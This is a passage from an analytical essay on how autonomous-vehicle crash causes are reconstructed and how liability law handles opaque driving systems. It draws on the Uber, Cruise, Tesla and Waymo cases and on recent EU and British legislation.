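| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
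| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The lidar tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it could not detect that she was crossing. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a bicycle would continue along its lane.

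The system finally detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it did not brake for another second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the system still did not brake hard, because its designers had allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

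The delay is the more shocking detail, but the lost tracking history probably mattered more. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second. From 44.6 mph (19.9 m/s), a car within those limits needs

- 25.6 metres for the 1.4 seconds in which braking builds up, which brings it down to 15.0 m/s;
- 15.0² / (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres to stop from there.

That is about 42 metres. The logged speeds put the car about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped if it had predicted her path by then. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. Braking at once, within the same limits, would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. Full braking could have stopped the car in about 21 metres, but only if the brakes had acted instantly.

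Investigators could work all this out because the system was modular. Its log recorded classifications, predictions and plans separately, and Uber's engineers had written the rules that connected them and could describe those rules. With a pure end-to-end network, the log might have contained only the sensor data and a path straight ahead.

The reconstruction is limited at the perception stage. The NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This omission explains the poor prediction better than it explains why the system kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

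Uber later replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said the new version classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests the repairs worked on this scene, although Uber ran the test itself. The new version also contained several changes, so the test cannot show how much each one contributed.

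The findings about responsibility hardly depend on knowing how the car classified objects. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, for cutting the crew from two operators to one, and for rarely checking the videos that would have shown operators' inattention.

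Prosecutors did not charge Uber (Streetsblog, 2019), but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash, which ended their claims without a public ruling on the company's liability. The mechanism of the crash was unusually well understood, so any gap in responsibility came from how the law treats companies and from the private settlement.

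### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran her over before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the car's data. Exponent found that the system had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. A side camera had filmed the woman's legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but didn't track her. The wrong classification and the pull-over rule explain why the car moved after the impact. Exponent's findings explain less about why the system lost track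 of her while her legs were in view.

Cruise's conduct over the following weeks hurt the company at least as much as the software did. Its staff showed officials video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems may have prevented some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it kept to the terms. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

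None of these penalties required an explanation of the network. The authorities had to establish what the car did, what Cruise knew and what the company told them, and the video and internal messages were enough for that. But Cruise could fix its cars only because it knew that the car had misclassified the impact and then followed a rule to pull over. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash.

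### Tesla in Key Largo, 2019

Benavides v. Tesla concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, so the human driver was legally in charge. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

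The two sides argued for years over what the car had recorded. Minutes after the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find this data. Their expert then recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla found the package on its servers. Tesla said it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the parked vehicle and a person near it but had not warned McGee.

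In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and oversold what Autopilot could do.

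The jury could decide between these arguments without learning why the software failed to brake, because the plaintiffs' case was about the product's limits, warnings and marketing. But the recovered data gave the plaintiffs evidence of what the system had detected, which they would otherwise have had to infer. They obtained that data only because their expert knew where to look.

In early 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so the award is not a settled precedent for other Autopilot cases. Even if it survives appeal, it would be an uncertain guide to robotaxi cases, because the verdict put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and robotaxis have no driver.

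### Waymo and the school buses

Compensating a crash victim does not fix the fault that caused the crash. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a good test of whether a company can reliably fix a learned system, and regulators have published much of the correspondence.

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after a news report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. The agency had only this one report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so it thought other incidents were likely.

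In December NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For every incident, Waymo had to supply video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. If the incident resulted in a crash or a possible breach of traffic law, Waymo also had to explain briefly why the driving system had acted as it did. If the video did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to show what else in perception or planning had influenced it. An American regulator can therefore demand an explanation of a driving decision, under threat of fines, whereas European privacy law probably does not let a victim demand one.

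#### Waymo's explanation

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. This version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 related citations but no collisions.

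This causal explanation is useful because it identifies the software change, the feature it triggered and the resulting action, and it suggests a repair. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. But the filing does not explain why the new predictions made a waiting car seem like an obstacle. Engineers can change priorities to suppress a bad conclusion without finding out what led to it.

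#### What happened after the fix

Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo made software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed its cars were by then better than human drivers at these encounters.

Studying the network would not have revealed the human error behind one later incident. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigation has not yet determined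 a probable cause. The wrong answer explains why the car moved off, but not why it needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights or why the assistant got it wrong.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles on November 6, 2026. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency opened the inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

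The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and almost a year has passed since. Suppose there had been 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the 35 or so school weeks that followed. Two-thirds would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had roughly halved. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency's filing marks the total as confidential. NHTSA had earlier asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to calculate a proper failure rate.

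The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, but not that opacity is the reason. Waymo may have found only one of several causes, a later version may have introduced a new fault, or remote assistants may have made more mistakes like the one in January. If NHTSA finds that the network was still misjudging buses for reasons Waymo had not identified, the case will be strong evidence that companies cannot reliably fix a network they don't understand.

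Waymo's other recalls show that a company can act before it has settled on a cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and they would normally need different repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that when Waymo's cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, the company gave them an interim remedy first. Restricting where or how a car drives can protect people while engineers look for the cause.

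### Laws that work around opacity

In two recent laws, European Union and British lawmakers accept that victims will rarely be able to explain how a driving system failed. The EU law makes it easier to prove a claim against a manufacturer, and the British law makes a designated company responsible for how the car drives.

#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on sale or into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, whether or not they were careless. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they were injured and that the defect caused the injury, but the directive makes this easier to prove in several ways.

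If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand. The court must then presume that the product was defective if

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury; or
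- an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal use.

If a defect is established and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The directive's preamble adds that claimants need not explain what about an AI system makes the proof difficult.

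In the invented version of Molly's crash, the girl was visible for 2.5 seconds and the car braked only for the last 0.6. Her family could use the images and the speed record to show that a defect was likely. If the company withheld the record, the court would presume a defect. Either way, the family would not have to find out why the network recognised her late. It would be up to the company, which has the engineers and the data, to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that no car could have stopped in time.

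Opacity could still help a manufacturer through one defence. A company can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The maker of an end-to-end network might argue that no known method could have revealed an obscure shortcut. The defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect, even if the company's own engineers missed it, so a court would probably ask whether more simulation or counterfactual testing would have exposed it.

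The old rules still apply to cars sold before the deadline, which will make up most of the cars on the road for several years. An update that substantially changes such a car may bring it under the new directive. People could dispute which updates are substantial, since retraining can change a network's behaviour in ways that are hard to describe.

#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving in Great Britain only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must have the money and competence for the role, and must ensure that the car keeps meeting the legal standard while it is authorised. If a car can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator has duties as well. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for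 how the car drives while the system is on.

This answers Matthias because a company that wants to sell self-driving cars agrees in advance to take responsibility for behaviour it cannot fully predict, and it may not later use that unpredictability as a defence. If a car jumps a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. These are regulatory penalties, so nobody has to prove intent. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

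The Act also provides for statutory inspectors, who can investigate incidents and compel people to hand over evidence. It states that their purpose is to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability. As in aviation, separating investigation from blame should make engineers more willing to talk openly. It also means that victims who want someone to be blamed must rely on other proceedings.

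Parliament made it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold information they need, with higher penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company in Britain that hid a dragging, as Cruise did, would therefore face criminal liability even if no one could explain why the car pulled over. The government plans to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027.

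### Where the cause still matters

Rules that compensate victims without an explanation of the crash often only postpone the question of what caused it. A British insurer that has paid a victim and wants to recover the money may have to show whether the fault lay in a sensor, the driving software or a badly maintained brake. The companies involved are better placed than a victim to argue about this, because they can afford experts and write access to data into their contracts, but they still need some account of the cause to settle the dispute.

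Proving fault usually takes more evidence than proving liability for a defective product. A claimant who accuses a company of negligence must show what it should have done differently and that this would have prevented the injury. In the Tempe case, most of the evidence concerned staffing and supervision. A claimant who argues that a company should have trained its network on more scenes of people crossing at night needs evidence that the lack of such scenes caused the failure. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI, so these cases will depend on each country's ordinary rules.

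Criminal courts have the strictest requirements, because they generally need proof beyond reasonable doubt of what a particular person or company did, and often of what they knew. Presumptions like those in the EU directive would be unfair in a criminal trial. An engineer who ignored repeated reports that a car failed to stop for children could be guilty without understanding the network, because the reports gave enough warning. If there was no warning and nobody can say what caused the failure, a conviction for causing a death would be hard to justify. This is the part of Matthias's responsibility gap that remains, and it may be right to leave it open rather than punish someone just to have a culprit.

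A court can presume that a car was defective, but engineers need to know the cause to fix the defect in a recall or prevent another crash. Uber, Cruise and Waymo could each trace the failure to a particular classification, prediction or rule and change how the car behaved. Japan is concerned that such tracing is difficult in end-to-end systems. The Waymo query will test how well a repair works even when the company has a specific explanation.
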